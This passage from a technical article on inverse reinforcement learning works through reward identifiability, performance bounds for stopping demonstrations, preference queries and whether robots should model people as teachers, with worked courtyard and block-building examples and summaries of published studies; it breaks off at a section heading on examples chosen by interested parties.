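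Bayesian IRL with a well-chosen prior is usually better for a handful of demonstrations, because the robot can estimate how much its plans depend on what it hasn't learned. Maximum-entropy IRL suits larger collections, where the averages are reliable. It also suits larger worlds, where Bayesian IRL takes too long because it has to solve for the best behaviour thousands of times. For example, Ziebart and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL on a map of Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments.

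### Differences that demonstrations can't reveal

Some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data, because some changes to a reward function leave the observable behaviour the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes these are.

One such change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. A perfect demonstrator would act as before. A noisy one would choose the best action more often, but the learner can't tell this from a drop in temperature. A walker with a penalty of 4 and a temperature of 2 keeps to the pavement 88% of the time, just like one with a penalty of 2 and a temperature of 1. So a learner that has to estimate the temperature from the same walks can't work out the scale of the rewards.

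Adding a constant to the reward for every step makes no difference in a task that goes on forever, but it does matter in a task that ends. If every step earned an extra point, someone heading for the gate would score higher by wandering around the courtyard first.

*Potential shaping* is a more general change that includes the harmless kind of constant. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, with zero for states where the task ends, and changes the reward to

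$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is minus the number of steps to the gate and there is no discounting, the new reward adds 1 point for every step towards the gate and subtracts 1 for every step away. Someone who starts ten steps away collects 10 extra points on any route that reaches the gate, because the points for going back and forth cancel out, so the ranking of the routes stays the same. An engineer reading the new reward might conclude that people enjoy approaching the gate, although the demonstrations fit the original reward equally well.

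Situations that never arise in the demonstrations leave a more dangerous gap. If a perfect walker always avoids the lawn, a penalty of 2 fits the record as well as a penalty of 6 or 600. Noisy walkers occasionally stray onto the grass, so with enough data their behaviour would reveal the penalty. But nobody can demonstrate a physically impossible step. If a side gate is locked, the demonstrations fit any reward for walking through it, and if a caretaker later unlocks it, the robot has no evidence about whether to use it.

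Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity about the reward harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, a robot that only needs to plan routes can ignore potential shaping. It can also ignore the locked gate, as long as the gate stays locked.

### Narrowing the possibilities with imperfect demonstrators

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour under a given demonstrator model. If we model the demonstrator as perfect, these are the reward functions under which no other behaviour would have earned more.

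Perfect demonstrators are hard to find. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds imperfect demonstrators, whose degree of imperfection the learner knows, to a perfect one, and finds that they can shrink the feasible set considerably. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the need for the perfect one. They give each demonstrator $k$ a declared bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. A reward function $R$ stays in the set if

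$$V^*_R - V^{k}_R \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

where $V^*_R$ is what the best behaviour would earn under $R$ and $V^k_R$ is what demonstrator $k$'s behaviour would earn.

Suppose a lawn and a flowerbed both lie in a robot's way, and going round either one loses 3 points for the extra time. The robot knows that the penalties for trampling the two add up to 10 points, but not how large each penalty is. Ann goes round the lawn and tramples the flowers, while Ben goes round the flowers and tramples the lawn. The robot also knows that each person's route scores at most 2 points below the best route.

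If the penalty for the flowers were more than 5, Ann would have lost more than 2 points by not going round them, so that penalty is at most 5. By the same reasoning about Ben, the penalty for the lawn is at most 5. Since the two penalties add up to 10, both are exactly 5. The robot should therefore go round both the lawn and the flowerbed, although it has never seen anyone go round both.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set always contains the true reward function if the declared bounds are true, and that adding a demonstrator never makes the set larger. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if their declared bound is small enough and they spend enough of their time in situations nobody else has visited. Two further results limit how badly the ideal behaviour could score under any reward function left in the set. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close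 to the ideal. The second can apply even when none of them is close, as with Ann and Ben, if the demonstrators together cover the whole task and their bounds are tight.

They tested the second case in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. With one demonstrator, the ideal behaviour scored 0.389 below the best possible score under the inferred reward. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.043. For a version of maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and all of these demonstrators were usually doing the wrong thing. In a second test, five demonstrators could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, a language model trained with the new method scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of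 the time. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

These are strong results for combining demonstrators with different skills, but they don't show that a few demonstrations are enough. In the grid, each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories, for a total of 2,000.

When the true bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones, then tightening them while checking how well the result performs, which takes more data. A bound that is too tight can exclude the truth. In the courtyard, a bound of 1 for Ann would limit the flower penalty to 4. No division of the 10 points would then satisfy both her limit and Ben's, so the robot would detect the mistake. In Kim and colleagues' formulation, the mistake might go undetected because the set of possible reward functions is never empty. It always includes one that scores everything equally, since that function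 makes everyone's behaviour perfect.

A constant reward function is uninformative but also satisfies the guarantees, because they require only that the ideal behaviour scores well, and under a constant reward all behaviour does. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the reward function in the set that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor.

### Stopping when the possible loss is small

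A robot doesn't have to wait until only one reward function is left. It can stop when its planned behaviour would do nearly as well as the best behaviour under almost all of the reward functions that remain plausible. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a calculation:

1. Draw a large sample of reward functions from the posterior.
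2. For each one, subtract what the robot's planned behaviour would earn from what the best behaviour would earn. This is the loss.
3. Sort the losses and find the one that is 95% of the way up the list. Financial analysts call this number the *value at risk*.
4. Move a little further up the list to allow for the limited sample. With 1,000 reward functions, the robot uses the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th, which gives 95% confidence that it hasn't underestimated the value at risk.

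Step 4 treats the samples as independent, but neighbouring samples from a random walk like PolicyWalk's are similar. Someone implementing this should space them out or draw more.

Brown and Niekum tested the calculation on 200 randomly generated 9-by-9 grids with eight kinds of terrain. Each demonstration was 100 steps long. The table compares their bound with an older one by Syed and Schapire (2008).

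| Demonstrations | Brown and Niekum's 95% bound on loss | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |
| 23,146 | – | 0.94 |

With Brown and Niekum's reward scaling, no behaviour in these grids could lose more than 10 points, so the older bound is not useful after nine demonstrations. Their own bound was at least as large as the true loss 98% of the time.

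Part of the improvement comes from a weaker guarantee. The older bound must hold even for the least favourable reward function, however implausible the demonstrations make it. The newer bound uses the prior and the noisy-rational model to discount such reward functions. This is reasonable if the demonstrator model is right, but otherwise the bound can be badly wrong. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time and the learner assumed the demonstrator's choices were nearly perfect, the bound often fell below the true loss.

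In a driving simulator, a single demonstration of 100 steps was enough to rank three driving policies correctly. The demonstrator changed lanes at random while avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One policy avoided other cars, one ignored them, and one tried to hit them. Their 95% bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, respectively. A simpler bound, based on how often each feature occurred, ranked the policy that avoided other cars as the worst of the three, because it kept to the right-hand lane, which differed more from the demonstrator's average behaviour than a few collisions did.

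The robot can also change its plan to lower the bound. In another small grid, one demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones but not by how much. The most likely reward function made red only slightly worse, so a robot using it would cross some red squares. When Brown and Niekum adjusted the plan to reduce the 99% value at risk, the robot avoided the red squares.

The choice of percentage matters because value at risk can leave out a rare loss, however large. If there is a 3% chance that crossing the lawn would lose 1,000 points, a 95% value at risk can leave out that loss, while a 99% value at risk would include it. Brown and Niekum note that the same method would work with other measures of risk, including *conditional value at risk*, which averages the losses beyond the cutoff.

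### How well the stopping test works

A loss of 0.25 points means little to someone teaching a robot to wash dishes. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the loss as a fraction of the gap between the best behaviour and random behaviour:

$$\text{normalised loss} = \frac{V^*_R - V^{\text{robot}}_R}{V^*_R - V^{\text{random}}_R}$$

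A value of 0 means perfect performance, and 1 means performance no better than acting at random. The user chooses a threshold, such as 0.3, and the robot asks for more demonstrations until its 95% bound on the value falls below the threshold.

Trinh and colleagues compared this test with two simpler rules. Under one, the robot stops when the last few demonstrations haven't changed its plan. Under the other, it sets some demonstrations aside and stops when its plan agrees with all of them. They used a grid and a driving task, in which a demonstration is a single action in a single state, and two continuous tasks, in which it is a whole trajectory. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when the robot never stops too early or continues unnecessarily.

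In the grid and driving tasks, the new test's accuracy was close to 1 at every threshold. The rule that waits for the plan to settle was significantly less accurate. The rule that sets some demonstrations aside was about as accurate overall as the new test but needed more demonstrations. A settled plan is poor evidence that the demonstrations are enough, because the latest ones may have been alike. Ten identical walks won't change the courtyard robot's plan to use the pavement, but they barely prepare it for its first shortcut.

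The number of demonstrations needed varied a lot between tasks. In a 5-by-5 grid with four kinds of tile, the bound came close to zero after five or six single actions. A related test stops when the robot is confident of beating an existing policy by a chosen margin. It needed an action from about 67% of the states in the grid and driving tasks, and about six trajectories in the continuous tasks. Trinh and colleagues report that the normalised-loss test needed similar amounts.

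Including some suboptimal demonstrations did little harm. The rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and overall accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were.

Eleven people then taught the robot in the grid and driving tasks, with the threshold set at 0.3. They didn't know which stopping rule the robot was using. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how well it had learned what they wanted.

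| Stopping rule | Grid: states demonstrated | Grid: rating | Driving: states demonstrated | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on normalised loss | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Plan stops changing | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Plan agrees with demonstrations set aside | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, so the study is good evidence that the test saves people work. The difference in ratings wasn't significant, and with 11 participants, the study provides little evidence about whether people prefer the result.

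The participants needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators at the same threshold, even though 14% of their actions in the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. The simulated demonstrators chose states at random, whereas Trinh and colleagues suspect that people picked more informative ones. If so, the participants were teaching, and the test's assumption of a literal demonstrator was wrong but happened to do no visible harm.

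### Asking about the choice that matters

The robot can ask for an informative demonstration instead of waiting for one. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses queries to reduce the value at risk. Trinh and colleagues had the robot request an action in the state with the highest bound on loss, and it needed demonstrations in about 13% fewer states than when the states were chosen at random.

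The robot can also show someone two trajectories and ask which they prefer. The usual model of the answer is the noisy-rational formula with two options. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the total rewards of trajectories $A$ and $B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid R) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(G_A - G_B)/\tau\right)}$$

This is the logistic choice formula, also called the Bradley–Terry model. The learner multiplies its posterior by the probability of the answer, as it does with the probability of a demonstrated action.

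The robot from the earlier example is uncertain whether the penalty for crossing the grass is 2 points or 6. It shows a resident two routes, the pavement and a shortcut over the grass that saves 4 points' worth of time. The shortcut is better by 2 points if the penalty is 2, and worse by 2 points if it is 6. At a temperature of 1, the resident's choice of the pavement multiplies the odds in favour of the larger penalty by 7.4. If the robot started from even odds, it is now 88% sure that the penalty is 6.

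It would take about 16 ordinary walks on the pavement to provide the same evidence. The gap grows rapidly if people choose more carefully.

| Temperature | Confidence in the larger penalty after one answer | Ordinary walks needed for the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 220 |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 24,000 |

Careful people almost always keep to the pavement when doing so is no inconvenience, whichever penalty is right, so the robot learns almost nothing from watching them do it again. If people always chose perfectly, no number of ordinary walks would be enough to show which penalty is right, but one answer would be.

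The improvement comes from the shortcut and has little to do with the question format. If the robot had asked about two equally long routes, it would have learned exactly as much as from one more walk. If it had watched someone reach the shortcut and take the longer route, it would have learned as much as it did by asking. The advantage of asking is that the robot can choose which two options to compare, without waiting for a real shortcut to turn up. A shortcut that saves 1 point or 10 would be a poor choice, because the person would probably give the same answer under either penalty. The best shortcut saves an amount midway between the two penalties.

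Comparisons can't always identify the reward function either. Skalse and colleagues point out that no amount of preference data can separate two reward functions that produce the same preferences. For example, potential shaping adds the same amount to the reward of any two routes with the same start and end, so asking someone to choose between those routes won't detect it.

Comparisons between demonstrators can also shrink the feasible reward set. Kim and colleagues add a constraint when the robot learns that one demonstrator did better than another by at least a certain margin. This constraint rules out the reward function that scores everything equally, which no demonstration can rule out under their method.

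## Allowing for demonstrations made to teach

The eleven people who taught Trinh and colleagues' robot needed far fewer demonstrations than simulated demonstrators did, probably because they picked informative ones. People who want a learner to understand often go further and depart from the best way of doing the task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of making coffee. Someone who makes a cup efficiently while a robot watches teaches it badly, because the robot doesn't learn where the spare coffee is or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate.

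A robot that assumes a person is simply doing the task can misread actions the person adds to teach it more. If the person opens a cupboard to show the robot the spare coffee, the robot may conclude that opening the cupboard is a step in making coffee.

### A model of the teacher

Ho and colleagues build their model of a teacher on top of the noisy-rational model of a literal demonstrator. The teacher works out what a learner who assumes a literal demonstrator would believe after each possible demonstration $d$. It then chooses one with a probability that rises with how strongly the learner would believe in the true reward function $R$:

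$$P_{\text{teach}}(d \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{learn}}(R \mid d)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{d'} P_{\text{learn}}(R \mid d')^{\alpha}}$$

where $P_{\text{learn}}$ is the learner's posterior. The exponent α sets how selective the teacher is. At 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows the teacher settles on the clearest demonstration. Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with numbers. Both "2, 2, 2" and "2, 18, 202" are examples of even numbers, but the first would make most people think the rule was "the number 2".

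The same thing happens with routes. Suppose a walker starts halfway along the south side of a tiny courtyard with gates in the north-west and north-east corners. She can reach the west gate in two steps, either west then north or north then west. A literal walker has no preference between these routes and takes a wrong step, say, one time in ten. If she goes west first, the learner ends up 97.6% sure that she wanted the west gate. If she goes north first, the learner is only 90% sure, because someone heading for the east gate could have started the same way and then made one mistake. A teacher with an α of 10 goes west first 69% of the time. A teacher with an α of 1 does so 49% of the time and walks to the wrong gate 6% of the time, so low values of α describe a rather poor teacher.

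The formula doesn't account for the teacher's effort, except that a learner may find a very inefficient route hard to interpret. When the penalty for extra steps is small, the model predicts that teachers will loop, repeating a movement that points clearly to one goal. Milli and Dragan use a version that makes the trade-off explicit. At each step, the teacher receives the ordinary reward plus κ times the rise in the learner's probability for the true reward function, so a teacher with κ = 0 is a literal demonstrator. If κ is 10, a step that raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 3 points, and the teacher will accept a detour that loses 2 points of ordinary reward.

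### What people do when someone is learning from them

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online for each of two experiments and gave half of them a reason to teach. In the first, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the "show" group earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

For two of the goals, one path made the goal clearer than the other did. Out of three attempts at each goal, the show group took the clearer path 1.82 times on average, and the do group 1.05 times. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001, with one person excluded for missing data). Arriving at a goal already identifies it, so the show group was adding clarity that the learner hardly needed. About two in five of the show group's attempts still took the less clear path. The show group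 also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

The second experiment used a harder lesson. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which made eight rules possible. The show group knew that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus. They visited a wider variety of safe tiles than the do group and stayed on coloured tiles when safe white ones were available. They also returned to squares they had already visited, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 in the do group. The show group still won about as many points as the do group.

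Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, which looks for the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable. Although the algorithm assumes a literal demonstrator, it came closer to the true reward function when it learned from the show group. This is encouraging for anyone with an ordinary IRL system, but Ho and colleagues didn't allow the algorithm to give any coloured tile a positive reward. Without that restriction, a literal learner could infer that someone who keeps looping over orange tiles enjoys them, and some of the benefit might disappear.

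### Why an expert performance can be a poor lesson

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is a game between a person who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't, in which both receive the person's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it to ask what the person should demonstrate if the robot will run ordinary IRL on her demonstration and then work alone.

In their example, the task is to make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

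Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1. The robot can conclude only that θ is below 0.5, so its best option is to plan for the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 points in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards.

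More generally, one of each is better for her than two staples if

$$1 + 50 > (2 + 90)(1-\theta)$$

which means that θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it beats two paperclips as long as θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Even when the robot expects an expert performance, then, giving one may not be the person's best response. The theorem is that such games exist, and it doesn't follow that an expert performance is always a poor lesson.

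Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation with 500 random reward functions on a grid. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, which matches feature totals. The simulated teacher balanced its own reward against keeping the demonstration's feature totals close to the average the robot would predict for someone with the true reward function. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas. The robot did better on every measure when it learned from the teacher rather than the expert.

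The robot's performance also depended on how much noise it assumed, and was best when it expected a moderately careful demonstrator. If it expected perfection, many reward functions predicted exactly the same route, so the teacher could not signal which was right.

### Choosing the smallest useful set

A teacher who knows how the learner works can look for the fewest demonstrations that will teach the task. This problem is called *machine teaching*, and Brown and Niekum (2018) solve it approximately for IRL in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They try to convey only enough about the reward function for the learner to behave as well as the teacher, not the exact function.

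Each action in a demonstration tells the learner that no alternative would have been better. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, then choosing action $a$ over action $b$ in state $s$ implies

$$w \cdot \left(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)}\right) \ge 0$$

where $\mu^{(s,a)}$ is the discounted total of each feature that the teacher can expect after taking $a$ and then acting as usual. A good lesson establishes all the inequalities that matter, with as few demonstrations as possible.

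Suppose a perfect demonstrator puts the penalty for walking on grass at 5 points, and the paths in the courtyard offer three kinds of choice. When the routes are equally long, she takes the pavement, which shows that the penalty is at least 0. When crossing the grass would save 4 points' worth of time, she goes round, so the penalty is at least 4. When it would save 6, she crosses, so the penalty is at most 6. The second demonstration makes the first redundant, so a lesson needs only the second and third. The learner still doesn't know whether the penalty is 4.5 or 5.5, but both values lead to the same choices in this courtyard.

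Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does this in general:

1. Work out the teacher's best policy and list all the inequalities that it implies.
2. Remove any that follow from the others.
3. Generate a candidate demonstration from each possible starting point and note which inequalities it establishes.
4. Pick the candidate that establishes the most inequalities still missing, and repeat until none are missing.

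They compared it with an older method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of the remaining reward functions. The table shows averages over 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action.

| Method | Demonstrations chosen | States where the learner then acted wrongly | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
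| Volume method, most thorough setting | 8.5 | 18.6% | 2.9 hours |

The older method's lessons are shorter because it stops too early. For instance, if it shows two equally good actions from the same state, the remaining reward functions form a flat slice with no volume. The method then stops, even though the slice may still contain very different reward functions.

SCOT's teacher never loops or takes a detour. Each demonstration is what an expert would have done from that starting point, and the help lies entirely in the choice of starting points. A learner that assumes a literal demonstrator therefore won't draw a false conclusion from any of them. (A person with an interest in the outcome could also choose starting points, for less helpful reasons.)

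The teacher must know the true reward function, so a robot can't use SCOT to choose its own questions, but SCOT provides a benchmark for them. On 100 random grids, Brown and Niekum found that asking for a demonstration where the value at risk was highest came close to SCOT's performance. Asking for one where the robot was least sure which action to take was no better than asking at random.

A teacher may also be wrong about the learner. In *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023) have a simulated teacher first watch the learner in a simple grid to infer its goal and how far it can see. The teacher then picks the demonstration with the highest predicted reward for that learner, minus a penalty for giving it. Learners did better with this teacher than with one that treated them all alike, and the advantage grew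 as the teacher's model of the learner became more accurate.

### Which mistake is safer?

A robot often can't tell whether a person is teaching or just doing the task. Milli and Dragan compare the harm done by wrongly assuming either one, and give a short proof that favours the literal assumption, that the person is just doing the task.

Let $H_0$ be a literal person and $H_1$ a person who teaches. Let $R_0$ be the robot that responds as well as possible to $H_0$, and $R_1$ the robot that responds as well as possible to $H_1$. The person and the robot share a payoff $U$, which could be the reward the robot earns or the accuracy of its inference. Then:

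1. $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$, because $R_1$ is the best response to a teacher.
2. $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$, because the teacher adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person would.
3. $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$, because $R_0$ is the best response to a literal person.

The second and third lines show that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching but gets a literal person. The literal robot still gains something from the teacher's effort, while the robot that wrongly expects teaching becomes overconfident, as in the courtyard example.

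A block-building game from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), gives an idea of how large the differences are. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, the person first. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If she wants the tall shape, a literal person is equally likely to put her block in either place, whereas a teacher puts it on top, because a block at the side would fit either shape.

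The table gives the chance that they build the right shape. The percentages are an additional calculation from the game's rules.

| Robot assumes | Person is | Prior for the wide shape: 1/2 | Prior for the wide shape: 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 100% | 100% |
| Literal | Teaching | 100% | 75% |
| Literal | Literal | 75% | 75% |
| Teaching | Literal | 75% | 62.5% |

The order of the two mistakes agrees with Milli and Dragan's proof, but it doesn't settle which robot to build, because that also depends on how common each mistake will be and how much there is to gain from being right. With the lower prior, assuming that the person is teaching gains 25 points if she is and loses 12.5 if she isn't, so it is the better choice if more than a third of users teach.

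Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also have a more direct objection to the literal robot. Suppose its prior for the wide shape is 1/4 and the person wants that shape. If she puts her block at the side, the robot raises the probability only to 0.4, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts hers on top, it puts its own at the side. Either way, they build the tall shape. This happens whenever the prior is below one third, even if the robot assumes that she never makes mistakes. A robot that expects teaching would have understood her first move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

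This is a good argument when people know how the robot will interpret them. If someone who doesn't know this wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side, she has still controlled the outcome, but she gets the wrong shape. Their strongest result also requires every goal to have a clear signal that the person can send without giving anything up. They tested it by computing results for the block game, without human participants.

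The second line of Milli and Dragan's proof assumes that the person and the robot share a payoff, so that whatever the person gains by adapting to the robot, the robot gains too. An opponent adapts to improve its own payoff, which may leave the robot worse off. The first and third lines still hold if $U$ is the robot's own payoff, but without the second line to connect them, the proof doesn't show which mistake is safer. The second line can also fail with a well-meaning person whose attempts to teach confuse the robot.

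### The test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. Each robot guessed which of the eight rules was true, and its accuracy was the proportion of correct guesses. Accuracy was significantly lower when a robot mistook literal people for teachers than when it mistook teachers for literal people, which is consistent with the proof.

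Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better with the people who were trying to teach. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so we can't conclude that the literal assumption works better with teachers. But the result shows that expecting people to teach doesn't always help a robot, even when they have a financial incentive to teach.

The robot that expected teaching outperformed the literal robot when simulated teachers followed the model exactly, so the problem must lie in how real people differ from the model. Milli and Dragan found that the literal model better described 89.7% of the people in the do group, while the teaching model better described only 70.0% of the show group. When they simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest were literal, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy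 barely changed.

They also tried modelling each person as following the teaching model for some actions and the literal model for others. When they assumed an even split for everyone, the robot that expected teaching was right 97% of the time. When they estimated each person's split from the data, it was right 90% of the time. At 90% it would still have beaten the literal robot, so mixing the two models explains only part of the result. Real teachers must also depart from the teaching model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan haven't identified.

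Giving the robot the mixture model didn't improve its guesses, even though that model predicted the show group's actions far better than either of the others. Milli and Dragan explain why with a small example in which a model that is better at predicting actions is worse at inferring intent.

Nine people each pursue one of two tasks. Of the three pursuing task 1, two take route A and one takes route B. Of the six pursuing task 2, two take route B and four take route C. An accurate model has these proportions right. A second model wrongly has two-thirds of the people with task 2 taking route B. The accurate model makes the nine observed routes four times as probable. But if the robot starts by considering the two tasks equally likely, the accurate model leaves it undecided about the three people on route B, and the probability it gives to the correct answer for all three is 1/8, or 0.125.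 The inaccurate model leans towards task 2, which is right for two of the three, and gives 4/27, or 0.148. (The paper prints 8/81, which would reverse the comparison, but one of its exponents is too large by one.)

The inaccurate model does better because its error cancels out an error in the robot's prior, which doesn't reflect that task 2 is twice as common as task 1. If the prior did reflect this, the accurate model would do just as well. But robots in practice have many other errors that can interact with the demonstrator model. An engineer choosing between two models should therefore compare both how well each predicts people's actions and how often the robot using it correctly infers tasks the engineer already knows.

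### Artificial learners that benefit from teaching

Several studies with artificial teachers do find an advantage in expecting to be taught. Brown and Niekum built a version of Bayesian IRL that favours reward functions under which the demonstrations look informative as well as good. For each candidate $R$, it finds the set of the same size that SCOT would have chosen to teach $R$, and measures the gap in informativeness between that set and the actual demonstrations $D$. It then uses the likelihood

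$$P(D \mid R) \propto \exp\left(-\lambda \cdot \text{gap}(D,R)\right) \prod_{(s,a)\in D} P(a \mid s,R)$$

The parameter λ sets how confident the learner is that someone is teaching it, and a value of 0 gives ordinary Bayesian IRL. In effect, the learner can reason that a teacher who wanted something else would have started somewhere else. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, the learner learned more from each demonstration than ordinary Bayesian IRL did. But SCOT also chose the demonstrations, so the teacher behaved exactly as the learner expected. This corresponds to the top row of the block-game table, where expecting teaching can only help.

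The largest gains come from a study with a different kind of learner. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained two simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks, with 35 possible goals. A teaching arm got an extra reward whenever it could tell from its own movements which goal it had been pursuing. If the red and green blocks start close together and the goal is to have only blue next to green, this teacher moves green over to blue, so that the demonstration doesn't suggest red matters. When the same movement could serve two goals, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for an ordinary teacher.

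They also gave some learners, which they called "pragmatic", the same extra reward for recognising their own goals. Each score below is the learner's accuracy in inferring goals multiplied by its success in reaching them.

| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Teaching | Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.76 |
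| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.82 |

This is compatible with the test on human demonstrations, because the pragmatic learner has no model of its teacher. It infers which goal would have led it to act as the teacher did, and the extra reward makes its own behaviour for different goals easier to tell apart. That is why it improves so much even with an ordinary teacher, whereas a robot that expected teaching should, if anything, do worse with one. The teacher also told the learner after each demonstration whether its guess was right, and even the smaller set amounts to 3,500 demonstrations. The study is therefore good evidence for clear demonstrations and for this way of training a learner, but it provides no evidence on whether a robot should assume that people are teaching.

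*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) describes a simpler experiment that comes closer to that question. A tutor drew coloured balls from a bucket in which purple ones were the most common. If the tutor avoided purple in five demonstrations in a row, the learner took this as a sign of teaching and inferred that purple balls were no use for either goal. This helped when the tutor really was teaching. Waiting for evidence of teaching before assuming it seems a sensible precaution, although a two-ball game is much simpler than a task in a kitchen.

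### People teaching real robots

The teaching models assume that people can carry out the demonstration they have in mind, but beginners sometimes can't. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people taught a robot arm by hand, by joystick and by gesture. Seven of them had never controlled a robot by gesture, and five had never guided one by hand. About 4% of the 168 demonstrations could have damaged the robot or its task board if the robot had carried them out. A robot that expected teaching might treat an odd movement as deliberate when the person had lost control of the joystick.

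Teaching also involves false starts. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025) describes a system that lets the user have the robot perform a long task up to a certain point and then demonstrate the rest again. Fourteen of the study's 16 participants had never taught a robot by demonstration. One participant asked the robot to carry on to the fifth point, saw it go badly off course, and had to reset it. The participant then let it run to the second point and demonstrated everything after that. This final demonstration starts in the middle because that's where the robot needed help, and a learner could go wrong by treating it as a demonstration of the whole task.

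Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate models of teachers. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) follows a similar idea. In its user study, people teach first with a robot's guidance and then without it, so the experimenters can measure whether the improvement carries over to a similar task.

Most reward learning still assumes that people are optimal or noisily optimal, according to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). In the paper's method, the robot uses the demonstrations to judge which features the person has taught reliably, then asks her to compare trajectories that differ in the others. Suppose someone shows a robot several routes around a lawn but never goes near the flowerbed. A robot that expects teaching might infer that the flowerbed doesn't matter, since a good teacher would have included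 it. With this method, the robot would ask her to compare routes that pass at different distances from the flowerbed.

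## Allowing for examples chosen by someone with an interest

A teacher picks examples that help the robot learn, but someone with an interest in the outcome may pick examples that steer it towards the behaviour they want. They can do this even if every example is a genuine recording of a person doing a task. People who control only their own demonstrations can also steer the robot, by acting as if they cared about something more than they do.

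### Three walks out of ten

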